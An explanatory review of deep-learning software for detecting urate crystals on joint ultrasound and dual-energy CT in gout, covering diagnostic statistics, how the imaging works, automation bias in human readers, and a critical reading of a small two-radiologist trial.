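# Deep-learning detection of crystal deposits in joint ultrasound and dual-energy CT: reader confidence, automation bias and human-AI workflows

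## Gout, the two scans and the terms used to study readers

Gout is a form of arthritis in which crystals of monosodium urate (MSU) build up in and around the joints and set off attacks of severe pain and swelling. Clinicians can look for the crystals with joint ultrasound, which uses a handheld probe, or dual-energy CT (DECT), which uses two X-ray energies. Researchers have built software that marks likely crystals on both kinds of scan. Many of these programs use deep learning, which means they learn to recognise a pattern from many example images. A clinician (called the "reader" in imaging research) then looks at the scan and the marks and decides whether crystals are present. The value of the software therefore depends on how often the marks are right and on what the reader does with them, especially when they are wrong.

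### The crystals and the needle

Urate is a waste product that circulates in the blood. When its level stays high for long enough, some of it can crystallize as monosodium urate (MSU). Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Status, challenges, and prospects of artificial intelligence application in gout diagnosis*, put the number of people with gout in 2020 at 55.8 million. Drugs that lower blood urate let the crystals dissolve, so a correct diagnosis lets doctors treat the cause as well as the pain.

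Calcium pyrophosphate (CPP) crystals cause a disease that can look much like gout. *Ultrasonographic Assessment of Calcium Pyrophosphate Deposition Disease* (Guedes, de Figueiredo and colleagues, 2025) describes CPP as forming mainly within cartilage, with a risk that rises with age and osteoarthritis. Some people with the crystals have no symptoms, while others get sudden attacks, called pseudogout because they resemble gout. CPP attacks affect the knee more often, and gout the ankle and foot, but location alone does not settle the diagnosis in a single patient. Urate-lowering drugs have no effect on CPP crystals.

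In the reference test for gout, a clinician uses a needle to draw fluid from the joint or material from a tophus (a visible lump of MSU in the tissue). An observer then examines the sample under a microscope, between two polarising filters set at right angles. The filters block ordinary light, so the background is dark. MSU is birefringent, meaning it splits light into two rays, and some of that light gets past the second filter, so the crystals appear as bright needles. A further filter, the compensator, gives them a colour that depends on their orientation. CPP crystals are usually stubbier and fainter, and they take the opposite colour in the same orientation.

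Many patients never have this test. Neogi, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *2015 Gout Classification Criteria*, note that primary and acute care services manage most cases of gout but do not commonly aspirate joints, and that fluid is hard to get from small joints. Bleeding and infection are further deterrents, according to *Gout of feet and ankles in different stages*. Even a successful aspiration can miss the disease, because the fluid may contain too few crystals to find in early gout, as *The Clinical Utility of Dual-Energy Computed Tomography in the Diagnosis of Gout* explains. *Musculoskeletal ultrasonography in rheumatic diseases* reports that microscopy may show no crystals in 25% of patients. Many imaging studies count a patient as free of gout when the microscope finds no MSU, so some of the scans they score as false positives may have shown real urate.

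EULAR, the European rheumatology alliance, has changed its advice on needle sampling for suspected gout. Its earlier diagnostic recommendations, updated by Richette, So and colleagues, advised a search for crystals in every person with suspected gout. The later *2023 EULAR recommendations on imaging in diagnosis and management of crystal-induced arthropathies* (Mandl, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2024) state that a clinician does not need fluid analysis to confirm gout once ultrasound or DECT shows characteristic signs of MSU. The task force's mean agreement with that statement was 8.79 out of 10, the second lowest for its ten recommendations, so the members had some reservations. In clinics that follow the newer advice, some patients will start treatment on the basis of a scan, with no microscope result to reveal a misreading.

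### What a reader looks for on ultrasound

Ultrasound builds its picture from echoes. Bone returns a strong echo and appears as a bright line, while healthy cartilage returns almost none and appears as a dark band on top of it. In gout, MSU crystals settle on the cartilage surface and add a second bright line above the dark band, a pattern called the double contour sign.

Gutierrez, Schmidt and colleagues, in *International Consensus for ultrasound lesions in gout*, polled 32 rheumatologists over three rounds to produce working definitions of four signs. The double contour is an abnormal bright band over the outer margin of the cartilage that persists whatever the angle of the beam. Healthy cartilage can also produce a bright surface line, but that line disappears when the operator tilts the probe. Aggregates are bright specks that stay bright when the operator changes the angle or turns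 down the gain (the amplification of the echoes). A tophus on ultrasound is a larger clump with a clear boundary and an uneven texture, sometimes with a thin dark rim. An erosion is a break in the surface of the bone, visible in two perpendicular views.

Pattamapaspong, Vuthiwong and colleagues (2017), in *Value of ultrasonography in the diagnosis of gout*, scanned the most inflamed joint in each of 89 patients with acute arthritis and compared the images with joint fluid. Fifty-three patients had gout and 36 had some other arthritis. The double contour appeared in 42% of the gout group and 8% of the others, aggregates inside the joint in 58% and 8%, and tophi in 40% and none. Aggregates in tendons distinguished the groups less well, appearing in 32% and 17%, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.14). The comparison did not include erosion.

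### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

The percentages for the double contour correspond to these counts of patients:

| | Gout | No gout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double contour present | 22 | 3 | 25 |
| Double contour absent | 31 | 33 | 64 |
| Total | 53 | 36 | 89 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 22 of 53, or 42%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 33 of 36, or 92%. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct (22 of 25, or 88%), and negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct (33 of 64, or 52%). In this group, a double contour was therefore good evidence of gout, but its absence was poor evidence against it. Of the patients with no double contour, 52% were free of gout, compared with 40% of all patients.

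Predictive values depend on how common the disease is among the people tested. In this study, 60% had gout. Among 1,000 clinic patients of whom 100 had gout, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean finding the double contour in about 42 of the 100 with gout and about 75 of the 900 without it. The positive predictive value would fall from 88% to 36%. Anyone applying results from a specialist hospital in general practice therefore has to recalculate the predictive values.

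Accuracy also depends on how many joints are scanned. Christiansen, Østergaard and colleagues (2021), in *Ultrasound for the diagnosis of gout*, examined 28 joints and 26 tendons in each of 82 patients. Sensitivity was 77% to 95%, depending on the sign and the reference standard, which was much higher than in the 89-patient study. Specificity was 88% to 95% for the double contour and tophus but only 32% to 59% for aggregates and erosions, probably partly because scanning more sites creates more chances of a false positive. *A prospective evaluation of ultrasound as a diagnostic tool* found that, within one group of patients, counting signs in every scanned joint instead of only the painful one raised sensitivity for gout from 60% to 84% and lowered specificity from 92% to 78%.

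Readers also disagree with one another. Gutierrez and colleagues gave their experts a set of still images and measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.98 for the double contour, 0.85 for erosions, 0.71 for tophi and 0.54 for aggregates. The participants had chosen and submitted these representative images themselves, which makes the task easier than clinical work. When Terslev, Gutierrez and colleagues tested the definitions on patients as well as on still images in *Ultrasound as an outcome measure in gout*, agreement between examiners was poor for both aggregates and the double contour. Much of the difficulty seems to lie in obtaining the image.

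### How CPP imitates the double contour

In the textbook case, MSU lies on the surface of the cartilage and CPP lies in its middle layer, where it shows as bright spots or a bright streak inside the dark band. But *Practical Use of Ultrasound in Modern Rheumatology* (Sapundzhieva, Sapundzhiev and Batalov, 2024) notes that CPP can also collect in the ligament just above the cartilage and form a bright line there, called the pseudo-double contour, which can be mistaken for a true double contour on a still image. CPP may also cause this confusion by breaking through from inside the cartilage and settling on its surface, as the rheumatologist Ralf Thiele warned in a lecture reported in *Gout, Imaging & Cardiovascular Disease* (Shapiro, 2021).

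Movement helps to distinguish the ligament deposits from MSU. When the joint bends, a line of MSU moves with the cartilage it lies on, whereas the pseudo-double contour and the cartilage slide in opposite directions. Cipolletta, Abhishek and colleagues tested this in *Dynamic assessment of the double contour sign by ultrasonography* and concluded that watching the sign move helps to tell the two diseases apart. It should help less with CPP that has reached the cartilage surface, since those crystals would presumably move with the cartilage too. Neither a reader nor a program can use this check on a single still frame. Löffler, Sattler and colleagues (2015), in *Distinguishing gouty arthritis from calcium pyrophosphate disease and other arthritides*, add that the double contour may be specific in highly specialised centres but still hard to use elsewhere.

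### What DECT adds

DECT software compares how each spot in the scan absorbs X-rays at the two energies and colours the spots that absorb them as urate does, usually in green. The reader sees these coloured spots over an ordinary grey CT image of the bones and has to judge whether each is crystal or artefact.

*The role of dual energy computed tomography* compared both scans with microscopy in 36 patients, in a study of acute gout and acute CPP arthritis. For gout, ultrasound had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 83%. DECT had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 92%, so it missed more gout but gave fewer false positives. Because the group was small, the 95% confidence interval for ultrasound's specificity was wide (52% to 98%), and the true specificities of the two scans could easily be equal or reversed.

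### The 2015 classification criteria

Researchers running a drug trial need a fixed rule for deciding who has gout. Neogi and colleagues wrote the current one for EULAR and the American College of Rheumatology (ACR). It applies only to people who have had at least one episode of swelling, pain or tenderness in a joint outside the spine or in a bursa, a fluid-filled cushion near a joint. If a trained observer has found MSU crystals in a symptomatic joint or bursa, or in a tophus, the person is classified as having gout without scoring. Everyone else gets a score of up to 23, and those who score 8 or more are classified as having gout.

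Imaging evidence of urate is worth 4 points, half of the 8 needed to classify a person as having gout. Either a double contour on ultrasound or urate on DECT counts, if it is in a joint or bursa that has ever been painful or swollen, and having both adds no points. A visible tophus also gives 4 points, as does a typical erosion on an X-ray of the hands or feet. The remaining points come from the pattern of attacks and the level of urate in the blood. Joint fluid without MSU subtracts 2 points, and a blood urate below 4 mg/dl subtracts 4.

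For example, a person might have had one typical attack in the ankle (1 point for the joint and 1 for the time course), during which they could hardly walk and could not bear any touch on the joint (2 points), and have a blood urate of 7 mg/dl (2 points). The total of 6 is too low to classify the person as having gout. If a reader then reports a double contour, even mistakenly, this adds 4 points, and the new total of 10 meets the criteria. Missing a deposit leaves the score unchanged, because the criteria give a clear scan 0 points, the same as no scan.

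The rule had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 89% in 330 patients whose data the developers had held back to test it. Without fluid or imaging results, those figures fell to 85% and 78%. Neogi and colleagues state that the criteria are meant for selecting people for studies, not for diagnosing patients, for whom they still consider aspiration essential. The later EULAR advice differs from theirs on how far to trust a reader's interpretation of a scan.

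### Automation bias and the crossover study

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of examining the evidence oneself. It leads to commission errors and omission errors. A commission error happens when the reader accepts a wrong mark or suggestion, for example by reporting urate because the software coloured an artefact beside the ankle green. An omission error happens when the reader misses a finding because the software did not mark it, such as a small tophus in a tendon that the reader would have noticed on a scan with no marks.

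Both definitions depend on comparing what the reader did with what they would have done without the software. Some readers would have mistaken the artefact for urate anyway, so the software did not cause their error, though it may have made them more confident in it. To identify automation bias, a researcher needs to know how the same person reads the same scan without the software.

In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same cases with and without assistance. A common format is the crossover design, in which each reader interprets every case twice. Half of the readers see the software's output in the first session and work unaided in the second, and the other half do the reverse, so the effects of practice are spread evenly over the two conditions. A washout period, often of several weeks, separates the sessions so that readers forget the cases, and researchers may also shuffle the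 order of the scans. Because each reader's aided readings are compared with that reader's own unaided readings, the result does not depend on whether the better readers happened to get the software.

The washout period is only a partial safeguard, because readers may remember a striking case for longer than a few weeks. A reader who starts with the software may also learn from it where to look and carry that habit into the unaided session, which would make the software appear less useful than it was.

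Average accuracy can hide automation bias even in a well-run crossover study. A reader who is right on 80 of 100 scans when working alone could reach 90 by no longer looking at the scans and copying every output from software that is right on 90. The study would show a gain of ten percentage points, even though the reader had repeated all ten of the software's mistakes. To detect this, researchers have to analyse the cases with wrong output separately, and they need enough of those cases to draw a conclusion. Accurate software may make only one or two mistakes on a small set of scans, or none, so some experimenters insert wrong output on purpose.

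## How software finds urate on dual-energy CT

Software can process a DECT scan in two steps before the reader interprets it. First, the scanner's software colours likely urate green, a step called material decomposition. A deep-learning program then searches the coloured image and either marks the green spots or judges whether they are crystal. Because this program starts from the green spots, it cannot recover a deposit that the first step left uncoloured.

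### Why two energies separate urate from calcium

A CT scanner measures attenuation, which is how strongly each small block of tissue, or voxel, weakens the X-ray beam. Scanners express attenuation in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. A scan at a single energy cannot reliably identify a material because, as *Virtual non-calcium dual-energy CT* explains, a small amount of a heavier element can attenuate the beam as much as a larger amount of a lighter one. A little calcium can therefore look the same as a dense deposit of urate.

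Two processes account for nearly all of the attenuation at the energies hospitals use. In the photoelectric effect, an atom absorbs an X-ray photon completely. Heavy atoms do this far more often than light ones, and the effect weakens steeply as the energy rises. In Compton scattering, a photon bounces off an electron and leaves its path. This depends mainly on how many electrons the tissue contains and changes little with energy. *Review of the application of dual‐energy CT combined with radiomics* gives Alvarez and Macovski's formula for the attenuation μ at energy E, which in simplified notation is:

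μ(E) = P · p(E) + C · c(E)

The curves p(E) and c(E) describe how the photoelectric effect and Compton scattering vary with energy. Physicists know both curves, and they are the same for every material. P and C are unknown numbers that describe the material in the voxel. One measurement gives one equation, which is not enough to find two unknowns, so the scanner takes a second measurement at another energy:

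μ(low) = P · p(low) + C · c(low)

μ(high) = P · p(high) + C · c(high)

Because c is almost the same at both energies, subtracting one equation from the other nearly removes the Compton term:

P ≈ [μ(low) − μ(high)] / [p(low) − p(high)]

The drop in attenuation between the two energies therefore reveals the photoelectric part, and with it the presence of heavier atoms. Calcium has an atomic number of 20, while the heaviest element in monosodium urate, sodium, has an atomic number of 11. Calcium attenuates a low-energy beam much more than a high-energy one, whereas urate has nearly the same HU value at both.

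### From two measurements to a colour

Clinical software can apply this principle with a few cut-offs instead of solving the equations. Christiansen, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Dual-energy CT in gout patients*, used the factory gout settings of a Siemens program, with X-ray tube voltages of 80 and 150 kilovolts (kV). These settings require the average of the two HU values to be between 150 and 500, which excludes most soft tissue at the lower end and dense bone at the upper end. They also require the ratio of the low-energy value to the high-energy value to be below 1.4, which excludes most calcium.

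Suppose a voxel inside a tophus measures 172 HU at the low energy and 164 HU at the high energy. The average is 168 and the ratio is 172 ÷ 164, or 1.05. The voxel passes both tests, so the software colours it green. The table compares it with three others. The bone values, for 80 and 140 kV, come from *Advances for Pulmonary Functional Imaging*, and the rest are invented examples.

| Voxel | Low energy (HU) | High energy (HU) | Average | Ratio | Colour |
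|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tophus | 172 | 164 | 168 | 1.05 | Green |
| Bone | 800 | 533 | 667 | 1.50 | Blue (calcium) |
| Soft tissue | 60 | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | None |
| Soft tissue with a little calcium | 210 | 160 | 185 | 1.31 | Green |

The last row shows how a false green spot can arise. Soft tissue alone is not dense enough to be coloured. The calcium adds 150 HU at the low energy and 100 HU at the high energy, the same ratio as in bone. This makes the mixture dense enough to pass the first test. It also passes the second, because the soft tissue lowers the ratio to 1.31.

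Changing the cut-offs can reduce one kind of error but increase another. Christiansen and colleagues describe two studies that lowered the 150 HU limit, to 120 and 130 respectively. Both showed urate more clearly but also produced more artefacts, which in one study caused patients to be misclassified. *The role of renal dual-energy computed tomography in exploring the gouty kidney* describes lowering the ratio cut-off from a default of 1.22 to 1.09 for abdominal scans to reduce false positives. Some programs calculate the ratio from a soft-tissue reference point instead of from zero, as in *Detection of calcium pyrophosphate dihydrate crystals in knee meniscus*, so the same ratio can mean different things in two hospitals.

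### What else turns green

Christiansen and colleagues measured every green spot in the hands, knees and feet of 27 people with suspected gout, excluding obvious artefacts in the nails and skin. The 23 people in whom microscopy had found MSU had 3,918 green spots in total, with a median density of 160.6 HU, a mean ratio of 1.06 and a median size of 6 voxels, or roughly a millimetre across. The ratio is as expected for urate, but the median density is only about 11 HU above the lower cut-off. At that size and density, image noise can create a spot or hide one.

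The team then sorted the spots by their measurements:

- 1,838 were smaller than 6 voxels and might have been noise.
- 1,501 were large and dense with a low ratio, and the team called these definite urate.
- 504 had a low ratio but a density below 160 HU, which could have meant dense tendon. Their locations suggested that most were urate.
- 75 had a high ratio and probably contained calcium.

The label "definite" may overstate the certainty of this method, since nobody sampled the individual spots and the team chose its cut-offs from the same data. One of the four people without MSU also had 115 green spots, 20 of which met the definition of definite urate. That person had CPP crystals in the joint fluid. The green spots in one knee had an average ratio of 1.24, well above that of urate but below the software's limit of 1.4.

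All 328 of the larger spots in the joint at the base of the big toe and in the tendon below the kneecap met the definition of definite urate. Every gout patient with green spots had some in at least one of these places. The team suggested that readers could avoid false positives by looking only there. But only one person without gout had any green spots, so the study could not show how well that rule separates gout from other diseases.

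Readers also have to recognise common artefacts. The 2015 classification criteria exclude green in the nail bed and skin, specks smaller than a millimetre, and green caused by movement, blood vessels or beam hardening. Beam hardening happens when dense bone or metal removes the lower-energy photons from the beam, which distorts nearby measurements. Lightly calcified cartilage and dense tendons such as the Achilles can also turn green. This green is harder to dismiss because urate also collects in tendons and on cartilage.

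### How often the colours are right

Bongartz, Glazebrook and colleagues (2014), in *Dual-energy CT for the diagnosis of gout*, tested DECT at the Mayo Clinic in 40 people with active gout and 41 with other joint diseases. They compared the scans with joint fluid examined under polarising and electron microscopes. Sensitivity was 90% (95% confidence interval 76% to 97%) and specificity was 83% (68% to 93%). DECT missed gout in four people, all of whom had acute gout that had begun recently. It gave false positives in seven people, all with advanced osteoarthritis of the knee, in whom the green that marks urate appeared in the cartilage or menisci.

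Those results cover only the one joint under investigation in each patient. When the team counted green anywhere in the scanned area, sensitivity rose to 95% and specificity fell to 56%. This found two more people with gout and added eleven false positives. Software that draws attention to every green spot could push a reader towards counting them all, unless the reader also judges where each spot lies and what it probably is.

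The study's third group was 30 people with inflammatory arthritis and risk factors for gout, but no MSU in their joint fluid under the polarising microscope. DECT showed urate in 14 of them (*CT May Help Diagnose Gout*, Diagnostic Imaging, 2014). Some probably had gout that the fluid test had missed. But a test with 83% specificity would give about five false positives in 30 people without gout, so the scan alone cannot show which of the 14 had the disease.

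Other studies have found different specificities. In *The Clinical Utility of Dual-Energy Computed Tomography in the Diagnosis of Gout*, sensitivity was again 90% but specificity was 75% among 120 people with suspected gout. Christiansen and colleagues cite specificities of 48% to 100% from earlier work. The studies used different scanners, joints and reference tests, so the range does not come from the colouring alone.

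DECT is least sensitive in early gout. In *The role of dual energy computed tomography*, the median duration of disease was 43 months in gout patients whose scans showed urate and 4 months in the nine whose scans did not. Four of those nine had been ill for more than seven months, so short duration did not explain every miss. Jia, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Dual-energy computed tomography has limited diagnostic sensitivity for short-term gout*, reached a similar conclusion in a larger group of 136 people with gout and 85 with other arthritis. Baer, Kurano and colleagues (2016), in *Dual-energy computed tomography has limited sensitivity for non-tophaceous gout*, also found limited sensitivity in people without tophi. The 150 HU limit helps explain these results, because a sparse deposit may not raise a voxel's density enough to turn it green.

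### The Mayo program marks green spots

Even when the colouring is correct, the reader still has to find the green spots. The gout patients with green spots in Christiansen and colleagues' study had a median of 47 each, and one had 1,308. Other patients have a single speck that a reader can easily overlook. In *Development of a deep learning model for the automated detection*, Faghani, Nicholas and colleagues (2024) at the Mayo Clinic built a program to find the green spots automatically.

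The program takes slices that the scanner's software has already coloured green for urate, blue for calcium and black for everything else, and stacks them into a three-dimensional volume. This input does not include the HU values and ratios behind the colours, so the program cannot check whether a green voxel has the ratio of urate or the higher ratio of lightly calcified cartilage.

The program is a U-Net, a type of neural network that assigns a label to every voxel. One half of the network shrinks the image in stages to capture patterns across a wide area. The other half restores the original size, and direct links between the halves preserve fine detail. The team compared two versions, SegResNet and SwinUNETR, and SegResNet performed better. Two musculoskeletal radiologists independently identified the green voxels to create the correct answers. The team used 28 scans for training, divided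 into seven groups of four, and checked the network on each group in turn after training it on the other six. It kept another 30 scans for the final test.

In *Deep-learning for automated detection of MSU deposits on DECT*, Faghani, Patel and colleagues (2024) describe a program that covers the green spots with a red mask to make them stand out and produces a file of their coordinates so that the reader can go straight to each one. The two radiologists who tried it still had to judge for themselves which green spots were urate and which were false.

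### What the Dice score hides

The development study reported an average Dice coefficient of 0.8934. Dice measures the overlap between the voxels that the program marked and those that the radiologists marked:

Dice = 2 × voxels marked by both / (voxels marked by the program + voxels marked by the radiologists)

On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (perfect overlap), the program scored 0.7868 for green voxels and 0.9999 for the background, an average of 0.8934. The green score is the one to look at, because nearly the whole scan is background, which makes the background score almost meaningless. In a scan of one million voxels, 100 of them green, a program that marked nothing would score above 0.9999 on the background and 0 on the green, for an average of 0.50.

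The study also reported that the program found 98.72% of the green voxels. If that figure and the green Dice score describe the same output, the program must have marked many voxels that the radiologists had not. For example, if 100 voxels were truly green, the program might mark 151 and get 99 of them right. Its Dice score would be 2 × 99 ÷ (151 + 100), or 0.79, and about a third of its marks would be wrong.

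Those extra marks may do little harm. If the program finds a 6-voxel deposit but also marks 3 voxels just outside its edge, the Dice score is only 0.80, yet the reader still looks in the right place. Extra marks elsewhere in the foot would be more of a nuisance, but the Dice score does not distinguish them from marks at the edge. The reported specificity of 99.98% does not rule them out. In a scan with a million voxels that are not green, it would still allow 200 to be falsely marked, enough to make 33 spots of 6 voxels each.

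A program can also get a high Dice score while missing an important deposit. Suppose a scan contains a tophus of 2,000 voxels and a separate deposit of 6. A program that outlined the tophus perfectly and missed the small deposit would score 0.9985. In another patient, a 6-voxel deposit might be the only evidence of gout. For diagnosis, the number of separate deposits found and the number of false spots marked per scan would be more useful than the Dice score.

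### The Jeonbuk program separates crystal from artefact

A team from Jeonbuk National University in South Korea and the University of Saskatchewan in Canada built software for the harder task of deciding whether regions coloured green on the scan are really urate. The software, described in *DECTGoutSys* (2025), works in three stages. First, a program crops the green regions from the scan and discards the obvious false positives. Next, neural networks classify each remaining region as tophus or artefact, with separate networks for small, medium and large regions. A final program combines these results to decide whether the patient has gout.

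The networks learned from 47 people with gout and 27 without. An early account of the project, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Final Puzzle of Gout Detection in DECT*, reports that the team tested them by six-fold cross-validation. This means dividing the data into six parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other five. The final analysis, *Enhancing diagnosis of gout with deep learning in dual-energy computed tomography* (2025), covered 18,704 green regions and gave these results:

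| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small regions | 81.5% | 96.1% | 88.5% |
| Medium regions | 82.7% | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| Large regions | 91.8% | 86.9% | 91.0% |
| Whole patient | 87.2% | 100% | 91.8% |

The network misclassified 18.5% of small deposits as artefacts, which is a concern in early gout, where a small deposit may be the only finding. Among large regions, it misclassified 13.1% of artefacts as crystal. The reported percentages imply that only about one in six large regions was an artefact, so the network had fewer examples of large artefacts to learn from.

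The program identified 41 of the 47 people with gout and made no false positive diagnoses among the other 27. With so few controls, however, that result is compatible with a true specificity as low as 87%. At least one control had come for a CT scan because of a possible fracture, whereas in practice the program would have to distinguish gout from conditions such as CPP disease and advanced osteoarthritis of the knee, which accounted for all of the false positives in Bongartz and colleagues' study. Testing the program on patients with those conditions from other hospitals would be more informative than further cross-validation on the same 74 people.

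### Which errors reach the reader

Marking green and deciding that green is urate are different tasks, so the Mayo and Jeonbuk programs leave the reader with different errors to catch. Three examples make this concrete:

| Finding | After colouring | Mayo program | Jeonbuk program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse early deposit, average 140 HU | No colour | Nothing to mark | Nothing to classify |
| Lightly calcified cartilage, ratio 1.31 | Green | Marks it if working correctly | Should reject it, but may accept it |
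| Small urate deposit | Green | Usually marks it | Wrongly rejects nearly one in five |

The main danger with the Mayo program is a commission error. The program finds green areas and marks them in red, so it can work perfectly and still mark calcified cartilage that has been coloured green. The mark shows the reader where to look but adds no evidence of gout, so a reader who treats it as a second opinion in favour of urate is counting the original colouring twice.

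The Jeonbuk program does try to tell crystal from artefact, so it could prevent some of those commission errors. But it also creates a new way to make an omission error, since it might label a real deposit as artefact and the reader might accept the label. When it mistakes an artefact for crystal, the reader may also find the error harder to dismiss, because the program has apparently already checked for artefacts. The two programs' accuracy scores are not comparable, because the Mayo program's 98.72% measures agreement about which voxels are green, while the Jeonbuk percentages measure success at telling crystal from artefact.

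### Deep learning before the colouring, or without a second energy

A neural network can also affect the result before any colour appears. Some manufacturers now use deep learning to reduce noise when the scanner reconstructs an image from its raw measurements. Many green spots are only just dense enough to be coloured, so a change in noise could add or remove them.

Diekhoff, Schmolke and colleagues (2024), in *Material decomposition approaches for monosodium urate (MSU) quantification in gouty arthritis*, compared two Canon scanners using syringes that held 8 ml of urate suspension in total. The newer scanner used a version of AiCE, which *Improving Image Quality in Computed Tomography-Guided Biopsy Using Deep Learning Reconstruction* identifies as a deep-learning method. With the syringes inside a pig's leg, the newer scanner detected an average of 4.52 ml and the older one 1.15 ml. The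 newer scanner also produced more green artefacts, especially near bone. Besides reconstruction, the scanners differed in how they switched between energies and how they identified urate, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference in results came from deep learning. Diekhoff and colleagues judged the better detection to be worth the extra artefacts. The experiment cannot show whether that is true for patients, because the harm an artefact does depends on whether a reader mistakes it for gout.

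Many hospitals have no dual-energy CT scanner, so Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CT radiomics with transfer learning features*, tried to predict urate from single-energy CT images. They trained their models on 425 patients and tested them on 180. Radiologists outlined one lesion per patient by hand, and the software analysed its shape, brightness and texture, along with features extracted by a neural network. The version that also used clinical information had a sensitivity of 90.5% and a specificity of 83.7%. Adding the neural network's features to the conventional image measurements brought no statistically significant improvement.

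That study used DECT as the reference standard, so the model learned to predict what DECT would show, including its mistakes. All of the images came from a dual-energy scanner, though the model used only one of the two energies, and the team has not yet tested it on ordinary CT scanners. Huang and colleagues propose the model as a screening aid, but 13 of the 49 test patients it classified as negative had urate on DECT. The team also excluded lesions too small or indistinct to outline, which are the ones readers would most need help with.

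## The trial of two radiologists reading dual-energy CT with and without software

Faghani and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic also tested their program on readers. They asked two radiologists to read 30 DECT scans with and without the program's marks. Both radiologists missed fewer cases of gout with the marks, but only three diagnoses changed, and the number of false positives stayed the same.

### How the trial worked

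The scans came from 30 patients, 18 with gout and 12 without. Nineteen scans showed the foot and ankle, seven the wrist and hand, three the knee and one the elbow. One reader was an attending radiologist (a fully qualified specialist) with ten years' experience reading DECT. The other was a fellow, a radiologist still training in musculoskeletal radiology.

Each radiologist read all 30 scans twice, two weeks apart. The program's marks accompanied a random half of the scans in the first session and the other half in the second, so each radiologist saw every scan once with the marks and once without. For each scan, they decided whether the patient had gout and rated their confidence in that answer. The team timed every reading and asked the radiologists to rate how helpful the program had been.

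Both readers were co-authors on the trial paper by Faghani and colleagues, and the attending also helped conceive the study. Both worked on data curation, so they might have seen some of the scans before. Faghani and colleagues had also held out 30 scans for the final test in their development study, and they do not say whether the trial used the same 30. Earlier exposure would affect aided and unaided readings alike, but it could make both more accurate than they would be on unfamiliar scans. The readers' involvement in the project is more of a concern for the helpfulness ratings, since they knew when they were using the program.

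### A few seconds saved

| | Attending, unaided | Attending, aided | Fellow, unaided | Fellow, aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reading time (seconds) | 107 | 102 | 190 | 183 |
| Mean confidence (0 to 4) | 3.80 | 3.74 | 3.30 | 3.47 |
| Mean helpfulness (0 to 2) | – | 1.7 | – | 1.2 |

With the program, the fellow read 7 seconds faster (p = 0.02) and the attending about 5 seconds faster (p = 0.15). Only the fellow's difference was statistically significant, but these results do not show that the program saves more time for less experienced readers. As a share of reading time, the attending's saving was slightly larger, at about 4.5% against 3.7%. The team also tested both time and confidence for both readers, and a standard correction for four comparisons would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. The fellow's result would then no longer be significant.

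Even if the saving is real, the fellow would have to read about nine scans to save one minute. Faghani and colleagues suggest that readers might save more time if they trusted the program enough to review the images less intensively. That is plausible, but it would also raise the risk of omission errors, in which the reader fails to notice a deposit that the program has missed.

### Confidence had little room to rise

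Neither reader's confidence changed significantly (p = 0.45). The paper gives the confidence scale as 0 to 4 in the methods but 0 to 2 in the heading of the results table. The heading must be wrong, because the averages lie between 3.3 and 3.8.

The confidence scale stops at 4, so the attending's unaided average of 3.8 could rise by at most 0.2. The attending must have given the top rating to at least 23 of the 30 scans to reach that average, and the program could not raise confidence on those scans. The fellow's average had more room to rise and rose slightly, by 0.17. Because the attending was hardly ever unsure, the trial gives almost no information about whether the program could reassure an unsure reader.

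The averages also combine confidence in correct and incorrect diagnoses, which the paper does not report separately. The average might not change even if the program made a reader more certain of correct diagnoses and less certain of incorrect ones, which would be an improvement. The opposite pattern would be harmful and could produce the same average.

The attending rated the program more helpful than the other radiologist did, giving it 1.7 out of 2, which means at least 20 scans received the top rating. Yet the program changed only one of the attending's diagnoses. The attending may have valued the marks because they made the green spots easier to find, which is convenient but doesn't show that the program improved diagnosis.

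### Accuracy as counts of patients

The paper reports accuracy in percentages, but the groups are small enough for counts to be clearer:

| | Gout found, unaided | Gout found, aided | Gout ruled out correctly, unaided | Gout ruled out correctly, aided | All correct, unaided | All correct, aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 16 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
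| Reader 2 | 16 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 26 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

With the software, Reader 1's sensitivity rose from 89% to 94% and Reader 2's from 89% to 100%. Specificity stayed at 75% for Reader 1 and 83% for Reader 2. The unaided results are close to those for DECT in *The Clinical Utility of Dual-Energy Computed Tomography in the Diagnosis of Gout*, so there is no sign that the two readers were unusually weak and would have benefited from any assistance.

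The paper's table does not show which reader was the fellow. According to the text, the program led the fellow to change two diagnoses and the attending to change one. Reader 2 gained two correct answers and Reader 1 gained one, so Reader 2 was probably the fellow. If so, the fellow did slightly better than the attending both with and without the program, but a difference of one or two scans is too small to compare their skill reliably.

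In all three changed cases, the reader called the scan negative without the program and positive after the program marked a tiny green deposit. The reference diagnosis was gout each time. In one example from the paper, a reader overlooked a small deposit between the cuboid and navicular bones on an ankle scan until the program marked it. This is the trial's best evidence that the program can help, because it shows a plausible way the improvement could have happened.

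### Three changes are too few

According to the trial's results section, the differences in diagnostic performance were not statistically significant, and there were too few changes for them to reach significance. The paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that the program "led to improved diagnostic accuracy", and Ma and colleagues repeat the claim in their 2026 review.

McNemar's test is a common way to compare two sets of yes-or-no answers about the same cases. It ignores the scans that a reader got right both times or wrong both times, and looks only at those where the answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If the program made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The probability that three changes would all go in the same direction is then:

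p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

The factor of 2 accounts for the possibility of three changes for the worse, which would have been just as striking. Five changes in one direction would give p = 0.0625 and six would give p = 0.031, so at least six are needed to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Even this calculation favors a significant result, because it pools the two readers' changes as if they were independent, although both readers saw the same patients and may have missed the same deposit.

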